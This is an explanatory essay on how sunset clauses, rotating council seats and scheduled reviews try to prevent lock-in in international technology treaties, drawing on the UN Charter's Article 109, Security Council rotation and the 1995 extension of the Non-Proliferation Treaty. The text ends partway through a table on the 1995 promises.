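# Sunset clauses, rotating seats and scheduled renegotiation as safeguards against lock-in in international technology treaties

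## What lock-in means and how treaties try to prevent it

International agreements on technology and security usually settle at their founding who votes, who inspects and who may possess what. The states that are strongest at that time have the most say in the drafting and often write their own advantage into the text. The United Nations Charter of 1945, for example, gave five named states permanent seats and a veto on the Security Council. Some agreements also contain provisions meant to prevent such permanence, such as an expiry date, rotating seats on the governing body, or a duty to meet again and reconsider the terms. Diplomats have written such provisions into agreements on satellites, nuclear weapons and the deep seabed, and some proposals for agreements on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) include them too. It is much less clear whether these provisions can keep a founding distribution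 of power from becoming permanent, or what drawbacks they have.

### Three forms of lock-in

In treaties, lock-in means a distribution of power or a set of rules that those subject to it can no longer change in practice. Writers on the long-term future use the word more broadly. *What is lock in*, a survey by Formation Research, defines it as "a situation where a feature of the world is stable for a long time", which is broad enough to include the Great Wall of China. The group follows Lukas Finnveden, lead author of a 2022 paper on lock-in and advanced AI, who asks whether a property of the world will very probably hold for a very long time. Some expect advanced AI to make institutions last indefinitely.

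Age is a poor test of lock-in for treaties, though. A ten-year-old voting rule that its opponents cannot change is locked in, while a century-old postal convention that its members could rewrite next year is not. Lock-in in a treaty is closer to a situation that the philosopher Toby Ord describes and Formation Research includes in its survey, in which people do not want the world they live in, but the structure of their society makes it almost impossible for them to coordinate to change it.

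Lock-in of this kind can have a legal, an institutional or a material source, and the remedies differ.

- **Legal lock-in:** the parties cannot amend the text, typically because an amendment needs the consent of the states that the text favours.
- **Institutional lock-in:** the same states always hold the deciding seats. This can happen under a text that is easy to amend, and even under one that provides for elections, if the same members win every time.
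- **Material lock-in:** one party controls the technology, whatever the text says.

One kind of lock-in can exist without the other. A space agency with equal votes, a rotating chair and a simple amendment rule may still depend entirely on one member's rockets, while a state that lost its technical lead long ago may still hold a veto. Material lock-in matters so much in bargaining because it gives the leading state a strong outside option, meaning that it can do well on its own if it leaves or ignores the agreement.

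### The devices

A sunset clause ends an agreement, or a duty within it, on a set date unless the parties renew it. The term became popular in the United States in the 1970s, after the Watergate scandal, according to *Sunset Clauses in International Law and their Consequences for EU Law* (Kouroutakis, 2022), a study for the European Parliament. Drafters can name a calendar date or count years from entry into force. They can apply the clause to all or part of the treaty and can make expiry depend on a condition.

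Rotation means filling seats on a governing body for limited terms, with rules on who may return and when. The return rules matter because a council with two-year terms and unlimited re-election can have the same members for fifty years. It also matters which seats rotate, since a council may rotate its ordinary seats while the same members keep the seats with a veto.

A scheduled review is a date or event, fixed in advance, at which the parties must meet to reconsider an agreement. The meeting can end with a report and no change to anyone's votes. In periodic reconstitution, the parties go further and remake a body's membership, votes or founding terms at set intervals. A related technique is the interim agreement, which commits its parties to negotiate a definitive one later.

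| Device | Legal lock-in | Institutional lock-in | Material lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | Reaches it, since the text lapses without an amendment | Reaches it if the governing body expires along with the duties | Does not reach it, and may free the leader from limits |
| Rotation | Does not reach it, since the seating rules are part of the same text | Reaches it if the deciding seats rotate and the return rules are strict | Does not reach it |
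| Scheduled review | Reaches it only if the states that the text favours cannot block a change | Same condition | At most indirectly, by reopening the terms once other states have caught up |
| Periodic reconstitution | Reaches whichever terms the parties must make anew | Reaches it directly | Same indirect route as a review |

The last column is the weak one because no provision about dates or seats transfers a technology from one state to another. An agreement can help indirectly by obliging the leader to share know-how or to buy equipment from other members, so that those members have better alternatives by the deadline. But if the leader widens its lead during the first term, it will negotiate the renewal from a stronger position than it had at the founding.

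### The default outcome

The effect of a deadline depends heavily on the default outcome, which is what the treaty prescribes if the parties fail to agree by the set date. In a hypothetical case, ten states found an agency to run a shared network of ocean sensors. Only one of them, Arden, can build the sensors, and it gets half the votes. The treaty sets a deadline fifteen years out, and any decision made then needs all ten states' signatures. When the deadline arrives, the other nine want one vote per state, Arden wants no change, and the talks fail.

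Suppose the parties disagree after fifteen years about whether Arden should keep half of the votes. If the treaty ends unless they renew it, the agency closes and Arden loses its votes. If the treaty only requires them to meet and reconsider the votes, and the existing votes continue unless the parties change them, Arden keeps its half for as long as it refuses a change.

The default also changes what Arden will accept before the deadline. Suppose the agency is worth 10 a year to Arden with half the votes and 7 with an equal share, one vote in ten, and that Arden could get 4 by running its own sensors alone. Under "continues unless changed", Arden keeps 10 by refusing equal votes, so it has no reason to accept 7. Under "ends unless renewed", refusing leaves it with only 4, so it does better by accepting equal votes.

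Expiry doesn't guarantee equal votes. The other nine also lose the network if the agency closes, so Arden may hold out for the old terms and get them. But Arden can no longer keep the old terms by doing nothing. Whether this helps the nine depends on what Arden would have without the agency. If Arden's own network would by then be worth 8 instead of 4, Arden would rather see the agency close than accept equal votes, and the threat of expiry would work against the nine.

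(Confusingly, lawyers who work on investment treaties often use "sunset clause" for nearly the reverse device. The Energy Charter Treaty lets energy companies take states to arbitration over policy changes that cost them profits, and its "sunset clause" keeps protecting existing investments for 20 years after a state withdraws. Kouroutakis calls this an entrenchment effect and points out that the treaty's amendment procedure, which requires unanimity, strengthens it. As Jackson (2024), in *The Energy Charter Treaty*, reports, climate activists accuse the treaty of slowing the move away from fossil fuels. "Survival clause" is another common name for such a provision, and a clearer one.)

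### What the law allows without such a clause

The closing articles of a treaty, called its "final clauses", normally deal with amendment, review, withdrawal and termination. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a handbook for drafters, lists duration among other matters a treaty may address. General treaty law fills any gaps that drafters leave. Its main text is the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969, in force since 1980, which largely codified customary rules that already bound states. The convention is often called the "treaty on treaties" (LegaCarta database, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*).

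Under Article 54, a treaty can end, or a party can leave it, either as the treaty itself provides or at any time with the consent of all the parties. If the sensor treaty had no deadline, the nine could therefore end it only with Arden's agreement. They also could not impose an amendment on Arden by outvoting it. Unless a treaty has its own amendment rule, under Article 40 an amending agreement does not bind a party that has not joined it, and the old text continues to govern relations between that party and the rest.

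The nine might try to leave instead. Under Article 56, a party to a treaty with no provision on termination or withdrawal may not withdraw unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. A state relying on either exception must give at least twelve months' notice. Even a successful exit may not achieve much, because a multilateral treaty generally stays in force for the remaining parties, as the legal scholar Laurence Helfer explains in *Flexibility in International Agreements*. A state that left the sensor agency would no longer be subject to Arden's votes, but it would also lose the sensors.

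Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, on fundamental change of circumstances, has conditions too strict for it to serve as a general remedy for outdated treaties. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the original circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the extent of the obligations still to be performed. A state cannot use the article against a treaty that establishes a boundary, or where its own breach caused the change.

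Suppose five other members learn to build ocean sensors. The nine could plausibly argue that Arden's monopoly was an essential basis of the original bargain. But their remaining obligations, such as dues and data sharing, would not have changed; only the justification for Arden's votes would be gone. Arden could add that everyone expected the technology to spread. Even if the nine succeeded, they would gain a ground for leaving, ending or suspending the treaty, but no right to a new distribution of votes. The procedure is also slow, since under Article 65 a state must notify the others and normally wait at least three months, and if any party objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement.

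The general law mostly protects whatever the founders wrote, so states that want a way out of the founding terms have to put it in the text at the start. Even then, under Article 70, the end of a treaty releases the parties from further performance but leaves intact the rights and legal situations they created by carrying it out, unless they arrange otherwise. Arden would keep the contracts it won through the agency and everything its engineers had learned.

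### Expiry against permanence: Jefferson and Madison

Thomas Jefferson argued for automatic expiry long before modern treaty law, in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* of September 1789. He claimed that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, so each generation may use it but may not burden the next, and can bind only itself. Using a mortality table by the French naturalist Buffon, he calculated that half of the people over 21 alive at any moment would be dead within 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up and concluded that every debt, law and constitution loses its validity after 19 years, and that enforcing it longer is "an act of force and not of right".

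The actuarial part of Jefferson's argument applies poorly to treaties, because the parties are states, which have no predictable lifespan. His answer to the objection that laws need not expire if each generation can repeal them is more relevant. He replied that unequal representation, factions, bribery and the checks on every legislative proposal all obstruct repeal, so people can control a law with a fixed term far more easily than one they must first repeal. This is the default outcome argument applied to legislatures. It is stronger for treaties, because a single party that benefits from the old terms can often block their repeal.

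Madison, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, answered in February 1790 that he admired the idea but doubted it would work in practice. He argued that a constitution that needed renewal every 19 years would lose the respect that age brings, create factions around each deadline, and might leave the country with no government if renewal failed. Some debts, such as those for repelling an invasion, also benefit people not yet born, who can fairly pay a share. In his sharpest objection, he applied Jefferson's reasoning about repeal to renewal, arguing that the obstacles that make repeal an unreliable protection against oppression would also make renewal an unreliable protection against anarchy. Property would lose value as each deadline approached, and those who wanted to revive the old rules would fight those who wanted new ones. Madison preferred to infer consent to existing laws from the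 absence of open dissent, though he still valued Jefferson's principle as a curb on unjust burdens for later generations.

Madison's worry has a modern counterpart in research on treaty design. Helfer compares an exit clause to an insurance policy, because states are more willing to join a treaty and accept deeper commitments if they can leave when things go badly. After the treaty enters into force, the same clause tempts states to leave when compliance becomes inconvenient, and partners who fear this will invest less in complying themselves. But very tight exit rules may prevent agreement altogether or lead to widespread violations. States resolve this trade-off differently across treaties. In a random sample of 142 treaties that Helfer cites from Koremenos and Nau (2010), 60 percent had an exit clause, but more than half of the security agreements had none.

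Much of this reasoning should apply to end dates too, most strongly where compliance is hard to reverse. A state that destroys a weapons stockpile or closes a plant can't quickly undo the decision, and it will hesitate if its rivals' matching duties lapse in ten years. Such a promise is valuable largely because it is hard to undo. But the value of a permanent ban does not by itself justify permanent privileges on the body that oversees it. Because a sunset clause can apply to just part of a treaty, drafters can in principle make the ban permanent and let the privileged votes expire, if the states holding those votes agree at the founding.

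## The UN Charter: rotating Council seats and a review conference never held

Under the UN Charter, most seats rotate on the Security Council, which handles questions of war and peace and whose decisions, such as its sanctions on Iran, bind every member state. Article 109 also scheduled a vote for 1955 on whether to hold a conference to review the whole Charter. Neither provision has ended the founders' privileges. The United States, Russia (in the former Soviet seat), China, the United Kingdom and France still have permanent seats and a veto, and the UN has never held the review conference.

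### The bargain of 1945

The great powers had already settled most of the Charter before fifty states met in San Francisco in April 1945 to write it. The United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and China had agreed on a draft at Dumbarton Oaks the previous autumn, and they could block any amendment proposed by a smaller state. In *Research note on the UN Charter*, a short and openly tentative study of what the founding might teach about agreements on advanced AI, van der Merwe and Hadshar judge that some kind of veto was probably close to inevitable. The US Congress insisted on a veto, and an American veto would have required a Soviet one. The planners also expected the UN to command serious armed forces, which gave each great power another reason to want a veto. France's permanent seat was much less certain. Churchill wanted a second European power to balance American influence,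 and France took some persuading.

The smaller states had no realistic prospect of a Charter without a veto. Without one, the great powers might not have joined, and the United States had already stayed out of the UN's predecessor, the League of Nations. Finkelstein (1955) explains in *Reviewing the United Nations Charter* that most delegations resented the permanent inferiority the veto implied and feared it would apply too widely, but accepted it as necessary within limits. He traces the special provision on review to their worry that the five great powers, acting together, would dominate the organisation. John Foster Dulles, a US delegate, later acknowledged that the Charter had won acceptance only because it assured states of a chance to review it in the light of experience (quoted by Justin Haner in Truthdig's *Momentum, Finally, To Change the UN Charter*).

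The other states also got elected seats on the Council, six at first and ten today. Under Article 23, in the United Nations' *Chapter V*, elected members serve for two years and cannot stand for immediate re-election. The General Assembly, where each member state has one vote, fills five of the seats every year. Under the UN General Assembly's *Rules of procedure*, it must consider first a candidate's contribution to peace and security, and also geographical balance. No such criteria apply to the permanent seats, because the Charter names their holders. A permanent member therefore keeps its seat even if its power declines, whereas it might lose the seat under a rule that reserves seats by technological rank.

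### How Article 109 works

Under Article 109, states first call a review conference, the conference then recommends changes to the Charter, and the member states ratify them. The following thresholds come from the full text of Article 109, as reproduced in *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review* (Bellion-Jourdan, 2026).

| Decision | Votes needed | Can one permanent member block it? |
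|---|---|---|
| Call a conference (general rule) | Two-thirds of Assembly members (129 of today's 193) and any nine of the 15 Council members | No |
| Call a conference (special rule for the tenth annual session, in 1955) | A majority of Assembly members and any seven Council members, of whom there were then 11 | No |
| Recommend a change | Two-thirds of the conference, with one vote per state | No |
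| Bring the change into force | Ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members | Yes |

A permanent member cannot veto a review conference, because the required Council votes may come from any nine members, including nine of the ten elected ones. But any proposal to limit the veto would need ratification by all five states that hold it. Ordinary amendments under Article 108, which do not require a conference, need the same ratification.

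Under the UN Charter, if no review conference had met before the General Assembly's tenth annual session, the proposal to call one went onto that session's agenda automatically. The Assembly and the Security Council could then approve it with fewer votes than usual, but they did not have to, although campaigners often describe the bargain of 1945 as a promise to hold a conference within ten years. The default outcome favoured the five permanent members at every stage, because the Charter stayed unchanged if the proposal was rejected or postponed, or if a conference met and one permanent member then refused to ratify the result.

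The drafters could in theory have let the veto expire in 1955 unless the members renewed it. But Congress and the Soviet Union insisted so firmly on a veto that they seem unlikely to have accepted one that other states could end ten years later. Accepting a weak review clause was probably one of the concessions needed to get any clause at all.

### The 1955 vote and its committee

On 21 November 1955 the General Assembly decided, by 43 votes to 6 with 9 abstentions, that a review conference "shall be held at an appropriate time". According to the record of the debate (UN General Assembly, 1955), the United States wanted an early conference and accepted the wording as a compromise, while the Soviet Union considered the Charter fully adequate and refused to join the committee that the resolution created. The votes against came from Syria and five Soviet-bloc states.

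India abstained, although its delegate, Menon, described it as under-represented in the UN. He objected to the word "shall" because it committed the Assembly to holding a conference, and political pressure might force one at a bad moment. He pointed out that the appropriate time could be six months or 100 years away, and that any change would still need the agreement of all the permanent members. Bolivia voted in favour, but its delegate thought a review could succeed only after the Cold War had eased. He also said the veto had helped hold the UN together, since a great power that could not block decisions might have left.

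New Zealand's delegate had argued for the resolution more defensively, warning that if the Assembly recommended nothing, it would in effect be declaring the review procedure worthless. Some states may therefore have voted to keep the option open without expecting to use it soon.

The Security Council agreed to the decision on 16 December. The Soviet Union voted against and France abstained, but neither could block it. Sharei, in *Reviving Article 109*, sees this as proof that the mechanism worked as designed. Bellion-Jourdan reads "at an appropriate time" as a diplomatic way of recording that states had not agreed to proceed. Both descriptions fit the evidence. The lower threshold allowed the decision to pass despite a permanent member's opposition, but the decision's supporters had secured their majority by leaving out a date.

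The new committee consisted of every UN member. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Committee on Arrangements for a Conference* (1959) states that the committee had to propose a time, place and procedures for the conference, and report in 1957. By Sharei's account, the Assembly renewed the committee's mandate in 1957, 1959, 1961, 1962, 1963 and 1965 without settling on a date. At the committee's meeting in September 1967, the Soviet delegate repeated that nothing justified a review. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Committee on Arrangements for a Conference* (1967) records that the committee then proposed only that the Assembly keep it "in being". The Assembly agreed but set no new reporting deadline, and the committee stopped meeting.

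The committee still exists on paper. Its chairman explained in 1967 that any member state could ask the Secretary-General to reconvene it, and that the Secretary-General would do so if, after consulting the members, he found a meeting desirable. Sharei argues that the 1955 decision also remains valid, because no later vote has withdrawn it. But the only deadline in Article 109 was for putting the proposal for a conference on the Assembly's agenda. Once the Assembly had voted, supporters had no further date to enforce, so opponents could delay the conference by continuing to agree that the time was not right.

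### The enlargement of 1965

States have amended the Charter only three times, and Hathaway, Mills and Zimmerman (2024), in *How to Reform the UN Without Amending Its Charter*, call the enlargement of the Council the most significant of these changes. In December 1963 the Assembly voted under Article 108, the ordinary amendment procedure, to add four elected seats, which took the Council from 11 members to 15, and to raise the votes needed for a decision from seven to nine. Among the permanent members, only China voted in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and the United States and the United Kingdom abstained. All five still ratified the amendment, which entered into force on 31 August 1965.

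Decolonisation explains much of this reversal. UN membership had more than doubled since 1945, and the new states wanted places on the Council. Sharei adds that ratification moved the decision from diplomats in New York to national capitals. President Lyndon Johnson cited the growth in membership when he asked the US Senate to consent, which it did by 71 votes to 0. On Sharei's reading, the Soviet Union relied on the UN to manage crises with the United States and did not want to stand alone against nearly the whole membership.

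Sharei concludes that a permanent member that opposes a Charter amendment in New York may still ratify it later. Ryan (2026), in *Reviewing the UN Charter*, argues more narrowly from the same events that powerful states are easier to persuade to accept more Council members than to give up a privilege, since the enlargement left the veto untouched. Ryan's reading seems safer, because the five permanent members gave up little in 1965 and would lose far more if the veto were limited.

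The amendment did shift some voting power to the elected members. Before 1965 the six elected members could not reach the seven votes needed for a decision without help from a permanent member. The ten elected members can now reach nine, which is enough for procedural decisions and for calling a review conference. They can also block a resolution more easily by withholding support, which now takes seven of the ten rather than five of the six.

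### What rotation achieves next to permanent seats

The bar on immediate re-election keeps any state from holding an elected seat for decades without a break. However, a former member may return after a gap, and Article 23 does not limit its total number of terms. Elected members vote on decisions that bind all UN members, and seven of them can block a resolution that all five permanent members support. This is a safeguard against joint domination by the five, which, according to Finkelstein, was the danger that most worried the smaller states in 1945.

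Rotation achieves much less against a single permanent member, because the elected members cannot pass a substantive resolution over even one veto. Sharei counts 320 vetoes through the end of 2025, including 155 by the Soviet Union or Russia and 94 by the United States.

The elected members' collective power also depends on how independently they vote. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, compared the foreign aid countries receive on and off the Council to test whether other states pay for members' votes. When a country joined, its aid from the United States rose by 59 percent and its aid from the UN by 8 percent. The increase in UN aid appeared to come mainly through UNICEF, the UN children's agency, over which the United States has long had considerable influence.

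Aid rose when a country won election to the Council and fell when it left. This timing counts against the explanation that members received more aid only because donors already favoured the kind of country that wins a seat. The fall also makes it unlikely that membership merely made a country more visible to donors, as Mother Jones' *Foreign Aid Used to Manipulate U.N. Votes* reports. Kuziemko and Werker found that aid rose more in years when a vote should have been worth more, which they identified by the number of *New York Times* stories about the Council, according to Marginal Revolution's *Bribery at the UN* (2006). Mother Jones reports a 166 percent increase in aid during very active years.

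These results make vote-buying a plausible explanation, but some of the aid may have rewarded votes that governments would have cast anyway. A poor country might also welcome the arrangement, since it gains two years of bargaining power it would otherwise lack. But rotation is a weaker safeguard against lock-in if a rich permanent member can buy back some of the influence that rotation spreads. That influence is still harder to buy permanently, because five new members join the Council every year.

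Money also seems to matter before a country reaches the Council. *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) finds that states that give more foreign aid are more likely to win election. Wealthy states can therefore have a considerable advantage even though all candidates are formally equal.

### The campaign for a review conference

The idea of using Article 109 returned to diplomacy in the mid-2020s. A coalition of civil society groups, also called Article 109, grew out of a 2024 meeting in Nairobi and formally launched in 2025. The Global Governance Forum's *Article 109, for a renewed UN Charter* sets out a plan in which the General Assembly approves a conference in 2027 and the conference opens in 2030.

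In November 2024 the leaders of Brazil, India and South Africa called for a review conference, almost seven decades after India abstained on the question. Haner reports that Kazakhstan and The Gambia endorsed the use of Article 109 at a meeting in September 2025, and that Romania called for it in mid-2026. At the 2025 meeting, 148 countries wanted some kind of UN reform, but this is much weaker than support for a conference. The Club de Madrid, a forum of over 100 former heads of state and government, has also backed a conference, according to the coalition's own news page, Article 109 (2026).

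In September 2026 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told the Assembly that the Charter needed review. She asked in particular to remove its references to "enemy states", meaning the enemies of the Charter's signatories in the Second World War. Chakraborty explains in *What is ‘enemy state’ in UN Charter, which Japan wants removed* that the Assembly recognised these clauses as obsolete in 1995 and adopted a resolution in 2005 to delete them. They are still in the text, and China and Russia have recently used the label against Japan's plans to spend more on defence. Wording that the Assembly considers obsolete can therefore stay in the Charter for decades and remain useful to states that can veto its removal.

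By early November 2026 the campaign had not secured a conference, and Ryan was still urging member states to begin the diplomatic groundwork. He concedes that no procedure can bypass the ratification rule, but argues that a conference would be useful even if the five permanent members ratified nothing. It would give the more than 140 members that were not founders a formal say on the text. It could also put the permanent members under public pressure and adopt declarations or agreed interpretations that need no ratification. For example, Ryan suggests it could reaffirm Article 27(3), a rarely applied rule that requires a party to a dispute to abstain from certain Council votes on it.

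Sceptics reply that years of negotiation would raise hopes that one permanent member could disappoint, leaving the UN weaker. Some governments also fear that a conference would reopen commitments on human rights and gender equality. Ryan answers that the high thresholds would make a regressive amendment difficult, though they would not prevent a damaging declaration. The amendment rule that protects the veto would thus also protect parts of the Charter that reformers want to keep.

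Supporters of a review conference have to decide whether to build on the 1955 vote or start again. Bellion-Jourdan discusses reviving the old committee, possibly after asking the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, but warns that the court could be slow or give an unwelcome answer. A new Assembly resolution would be cleaner, but it would need the two-thirds majority and nine Council votes. He recommends seeking consensus in both bodies, so that no group of states appears to force a review on the others through procedure.

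The separate negotiations on Security Council reform have run since 2009 without producing a package. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan, known as the G4, want more permanent seats and more elected ones. In 2026 they claimed the explicit support of over 110 states, according to a United Nations transcript. That is a majority, but an amendment needs ratification by 129 states. The plan could also make later reform harder, because more states could block the next change if the ratification rule gave new permanent members the same standing as the current ones.

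### Reform without amendment

Hathaway and colleagues argue that reformers should focus on changing how states interpret and use the existing Charter. In their account, a crisis leads someone to propose a new reading of the text. States argue over the proposal until they reach a shared understanding, then consolidate it through practice. The process can fail early, as it did during the Syrian civil war, when no proposal for change emerged. But they find nine successful episodes in the UN's history, including the development of peacekeeping operations.

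Two of these reforms directly address Council deadlock. Under the Uniting for Peace resolution of 1950, the Assembly can call an emergency special session when the Council fails to act on a threat to peace. Since the Veto Initiative of 2022, every veto has automatically triggered an Assembly debate within ten working days, so nobody has to gather support for one. Hathaway and colleagues think the resulting pressure probably helped pass two Council resolutions calling for a ceasefire in Gaza.

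This approach has a better record than attempts to call a conference, and the permanent members cannot veto it. The Assembly can also use it in any ordinary session, which weakens part of Ryan's case, since many of the declarations he hopes for do not require a special conference. A conference would focus political attention and provide a route to formal amendment, but it is uncertain whether these benefits would justify years of preparation.

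Reinterpretation is also limited, because the Assembly's resolutions are generally not binding and a debate after a veto does not overturn it. A voluntary restriction on the veto would go further, but only if the states that hold the veto agreed. France and Mexico have proposed that the permanent members restrain their use of the veto in cases of mass atrocity. Sharei reports that by May 2026, 118 of the 193 UN members supported the proposal, but France was the only one of the five permanent members that had committed to it.

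## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: a 25-year term made permanent

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 contained a much stronger deadline than Article 109 of the UN Charter. Its parties had to meet 25 years after it took effect and decide by majority vote how long it would continue, and no nuclear power could veto their choice. In May 1995 they made the treaty permanent. Critics say that by doing so, the states without nuclear weapons gave up their only leverage over the states that have them.

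### An unequal bargain

Article IX(3) in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so no state can join the group by testing a weapon later. The United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China qualified, the same five that hold permanent seats on the Security Council.

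The non-nuclear states promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept inspections of their peaceful nuclear activities by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to give weapons to anyone or help other states build them, but the treaty sets no date for them to give up their own. Article VI only requires all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and disarming. The non-nuclear states' main duty therefore applies immediately, while the five can keep their arsenals for as long as negotiations fail.

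The treaty is also a clear case of legal lock-in, because an amendment needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the IAEA's governing board.

Both superpowers wanted a treaty of unlimited duration. Italy and Switzerland led the resistance in the 1960s, arguing that non-nuclear states could not commit themselves permanently without firm assurances that the nuclear powers would disarm. Some of the doubters, including West Germany, also had reasons to keep the option of building nuclear weapons if their security worsened. The superpowers conceded an initial term of 25 years.

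### What Article X(2) left open

Article X(2) required a conference in 1995 to choose between continuing the treaty indefinitely and extending it for "an additional fixed period or periods". The decision needed a majority of all the parties, then 90 of 178, so a state's absence had the same effect as a vote against every proposal. Only 84 of 140 parties had attended the 1990 review conference, so American officials worked hard to raise attendance. They got the 1995 meeting moved from Geneva to New York, where more small states have diplomats, and the US Department of Energy paid for a representative of Palau to fly in.

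The parties could not vote to end the treaty in 1995. The closest option was to extend it for a single further period, after which it would expire. A non-nuclear state angry about the lack of disarmament could support a short extension or help prevent a majority for any option, but it could not threaten to end the treaty that year.

The article also did not specify what would happen if the conference failed to decide. Thomas Graham, who later led the American campaign for extension, had argued since 1989 that the treaty would then stay in force until the parties agreed otherwise. If he was right, a deadlock would have given the United States most of what it wanted. Others feared that a deadlock would put the treaty's legal force in doubt. That would have hurt the non-nuclear states too, since most of them relied on the treaty to keep their neighbours from building weapons.

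### The rival proposals

The proposals differed mainly in what would happen when a period ended.

| Proposal | What happens at the end of a period | Support in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite extension without conditions | There are no further periods | Canada's draft, with 111 co-sponsors by 11 May |
| Indefinite extension with recommendations on disarmament | There are no further periods | Mexico, which sought no co-sponsors |
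| Automatic rolling periods of 25 years | The next period starts unless a majority votes against it | 14 states of the Non-Aligned Movement |
| Rolling periods with a positive vote | The next period starts only if a majority votes for it | Identified in a South African legal opinion, and popular with several delegations beforehand |
| One further fixed period | The treaty ends | Nigeria, among others |

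In *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension* (1995), Rauf and Johnson count about 80 states that backed indefinite extension in the opening debate, 10 that opposed it and seven that offered alternatives. The rest had not committed themselves. Most leaders of the Non-Aligned Movement, the large group of states outside both Cold War blocs, disliked indefinite extension but could not agree on a substitute. Most of them had first rejected the 25-year rolling option because they thought it amounted to indefinite extension, according to *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995), a report by ACRONYM, the disarmament group Johnson represented at the conference. They came to support the automatic version of that option at a meeting in Bandung, Indonesia, in late April, when the conference was half over. The wider movement then refused to endorse it.

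South Africa's position was pivotal. The country had dismantled a small nuclear arsenal and joined the treaty in 1991. Du Preez (2026), a member of its delegation, recalls in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* that officials first recommended rolling periods of perhaps 15 years, each renewed by a positive vote. Thabo Mbeki, then deputy president, overruled them at a meeting in early April because he thought the treaty too important to put at risk. He wanted South Africa to support indefinite extension together with a set of principles that would carry moral weight. President Bill Clinton had written to Nelson Mandela in February to ask for his support, but du Preez found no evidence that American pressure moved Mbeki. Du Preez is hardly a neutral witness, although he draws on internal memoranda from the time.

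### Pressure and the secret ballot

Canada ran the campaign for indefinite extension in close contact with the United States and the United Kingdom. It drew up a list of 74 governments to lobby and gathered signatures for a draft decision a few lines long. It had the 90 signatures it needed by 4 May and 103 by the next day.

Some governments suffered consequences for opposing the campaign, or feared they would. Mexico had just needed an American rescue in its currency crisis, and ACRONYM describes its ambassador as staying to the end "with his hands tied". Venezuela's ambassador resigned in the final week, when his government switched to supporting indefinite extension. The larger nuclear powers also signalled that a short or insecure treaty could end nuclear cooperation, which mattered to states with civilian programmes.

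Rauf and Johnson accept that the pressure was sometimes heavy but doubt that it decided the result. In their view, most states had concluded independently that their security required indefinite extension or something close to it, and the lobbying annoyed several governments that were already in favour. Rauf had served on the Canadian delegation, so he may have been inclined to believe that states joined the majority freely. But a state surrounded by potential nuclear powers had good reasons of its own to want a durable treaty.

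Many non-aligned states demanded a secret ballot, which would have let a government vote against the nuclear powers without risking retaliation. The nuclear powers wanted an open vote. The dispute lasted so long that the conference did not adopt its rules of procedure until 10 May, the day before the decision. ACRONYM thinks the dispute may have changed the outcome considerably, because the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Russia had expected to force a vote and win it. They could not hold one until the rules were settled, which gave opponents time to bargain for concessions.

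Indefinite extension might not have won a vote. Du Preez says that many signatories of the Canadian list had no instructions from their capitals and probably would have voted for a rolling extension. He cites a survey of delegations' statements by two advocacy groups, which found 63 to 73 in favour of unconditional extension and about 92 undecided or in favour of something else. Some states may well have withdrawn their support in a secret ballot. But his claim that the list was not public is hard to reconcile with Rauf and Johnson's report that the sponsors of Canada's proposal were read out in a plenary session on 5 May. More than 90 delegations attended each of the two meetings that Canada called for the sponsors on 10 and 11 May. A majority in an open vote therefore seems likely, though perhaps a narrow and resentful one.

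### A decision without a vote

The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, wanted to avoid such a result. He gathered about 25 delegations for private talks on the basis of South Africa's proposal, and put forward wording on extension only after they had agreed on the rest. The texts that the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference (1995) adopted on 11 May were three decisions and a resolution:

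- **A stronger review process:** the parties would hold a review conference every five years, with preparatory meetings in each of the three years before it. The original treaty had required only one such conference, in 1975, and left later ones to the request of a majority.
- **Principles and objectives:** negotiators would complete a ban on all nuclear tests by 1996 and begin talks at once on a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons. The nuclear powers would make "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals, with elimination as the ultimate goal.
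- **Indefinite extension:** the treaty would stay in force for good.
- **The Middle East:** the resolution called for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction and urged all states in the region to join the treaty. It was aimed at Israel but did not name it.

The United States, the United Kingdom and Russia sponsored the Middle East resolution, which the Arab states had made their condition for accepting the extension.

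The wording of the extension decision let governments that opposed a permanent treaty save face. It stated that the treaty would continue indefinitely "as a majority exists" for that option, without claiming that all parties wanted it. A government could therefore let the decision pass and tell its public that it had only acknowledged the majority. Dhanapala declared the decision adopted without a vote, and none of the 174 participating states formally objected. The next day the conference ended without an agreed review of the treaty's first 25 years because the states could not resolve their differences over disarmament.

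The delegates quickly disagreed about what they had decided. Graham told reporters that the extension was legally binding and the other two decisions were binding only politically. Indonesia's ambassador called the three decisions a package of equal importance, and Iran's described the result as a "conditional indefinite extension". Graham's reading was stronger in law. As Rauf and Johnson explain, if a nuclear power broke the promises in the other two decisions, political support for the treaty would weaken, but the extension would remain permanent.

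### Did the non-nuclear states give up their leverage?

Events in the weeks after the conference support the critics. On 15 May, four days after promising "utmost restraint" on testing, China exploded a nuclear device. According to ACRONYM, diplomats had worked to persuade its military to wait until the conference ended. In June, France announced that it would resume testing. The Pentagon had reportedly received permission to propose that the test ban allow small explosions, as long as it waited until the extension was secure. These cases suggest that the approaching decision had restrained the nuclear powers, and that the restraint weakened once they had the extension.

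The longer record is also poor:

| Promise of 1995 | Result by mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| A complete test ban treaty by 1996 | States finished and signed it in 1996, but it has not entered into force |
| Immediate talks on a ban on producing weapons material | Negotiations have not begun |
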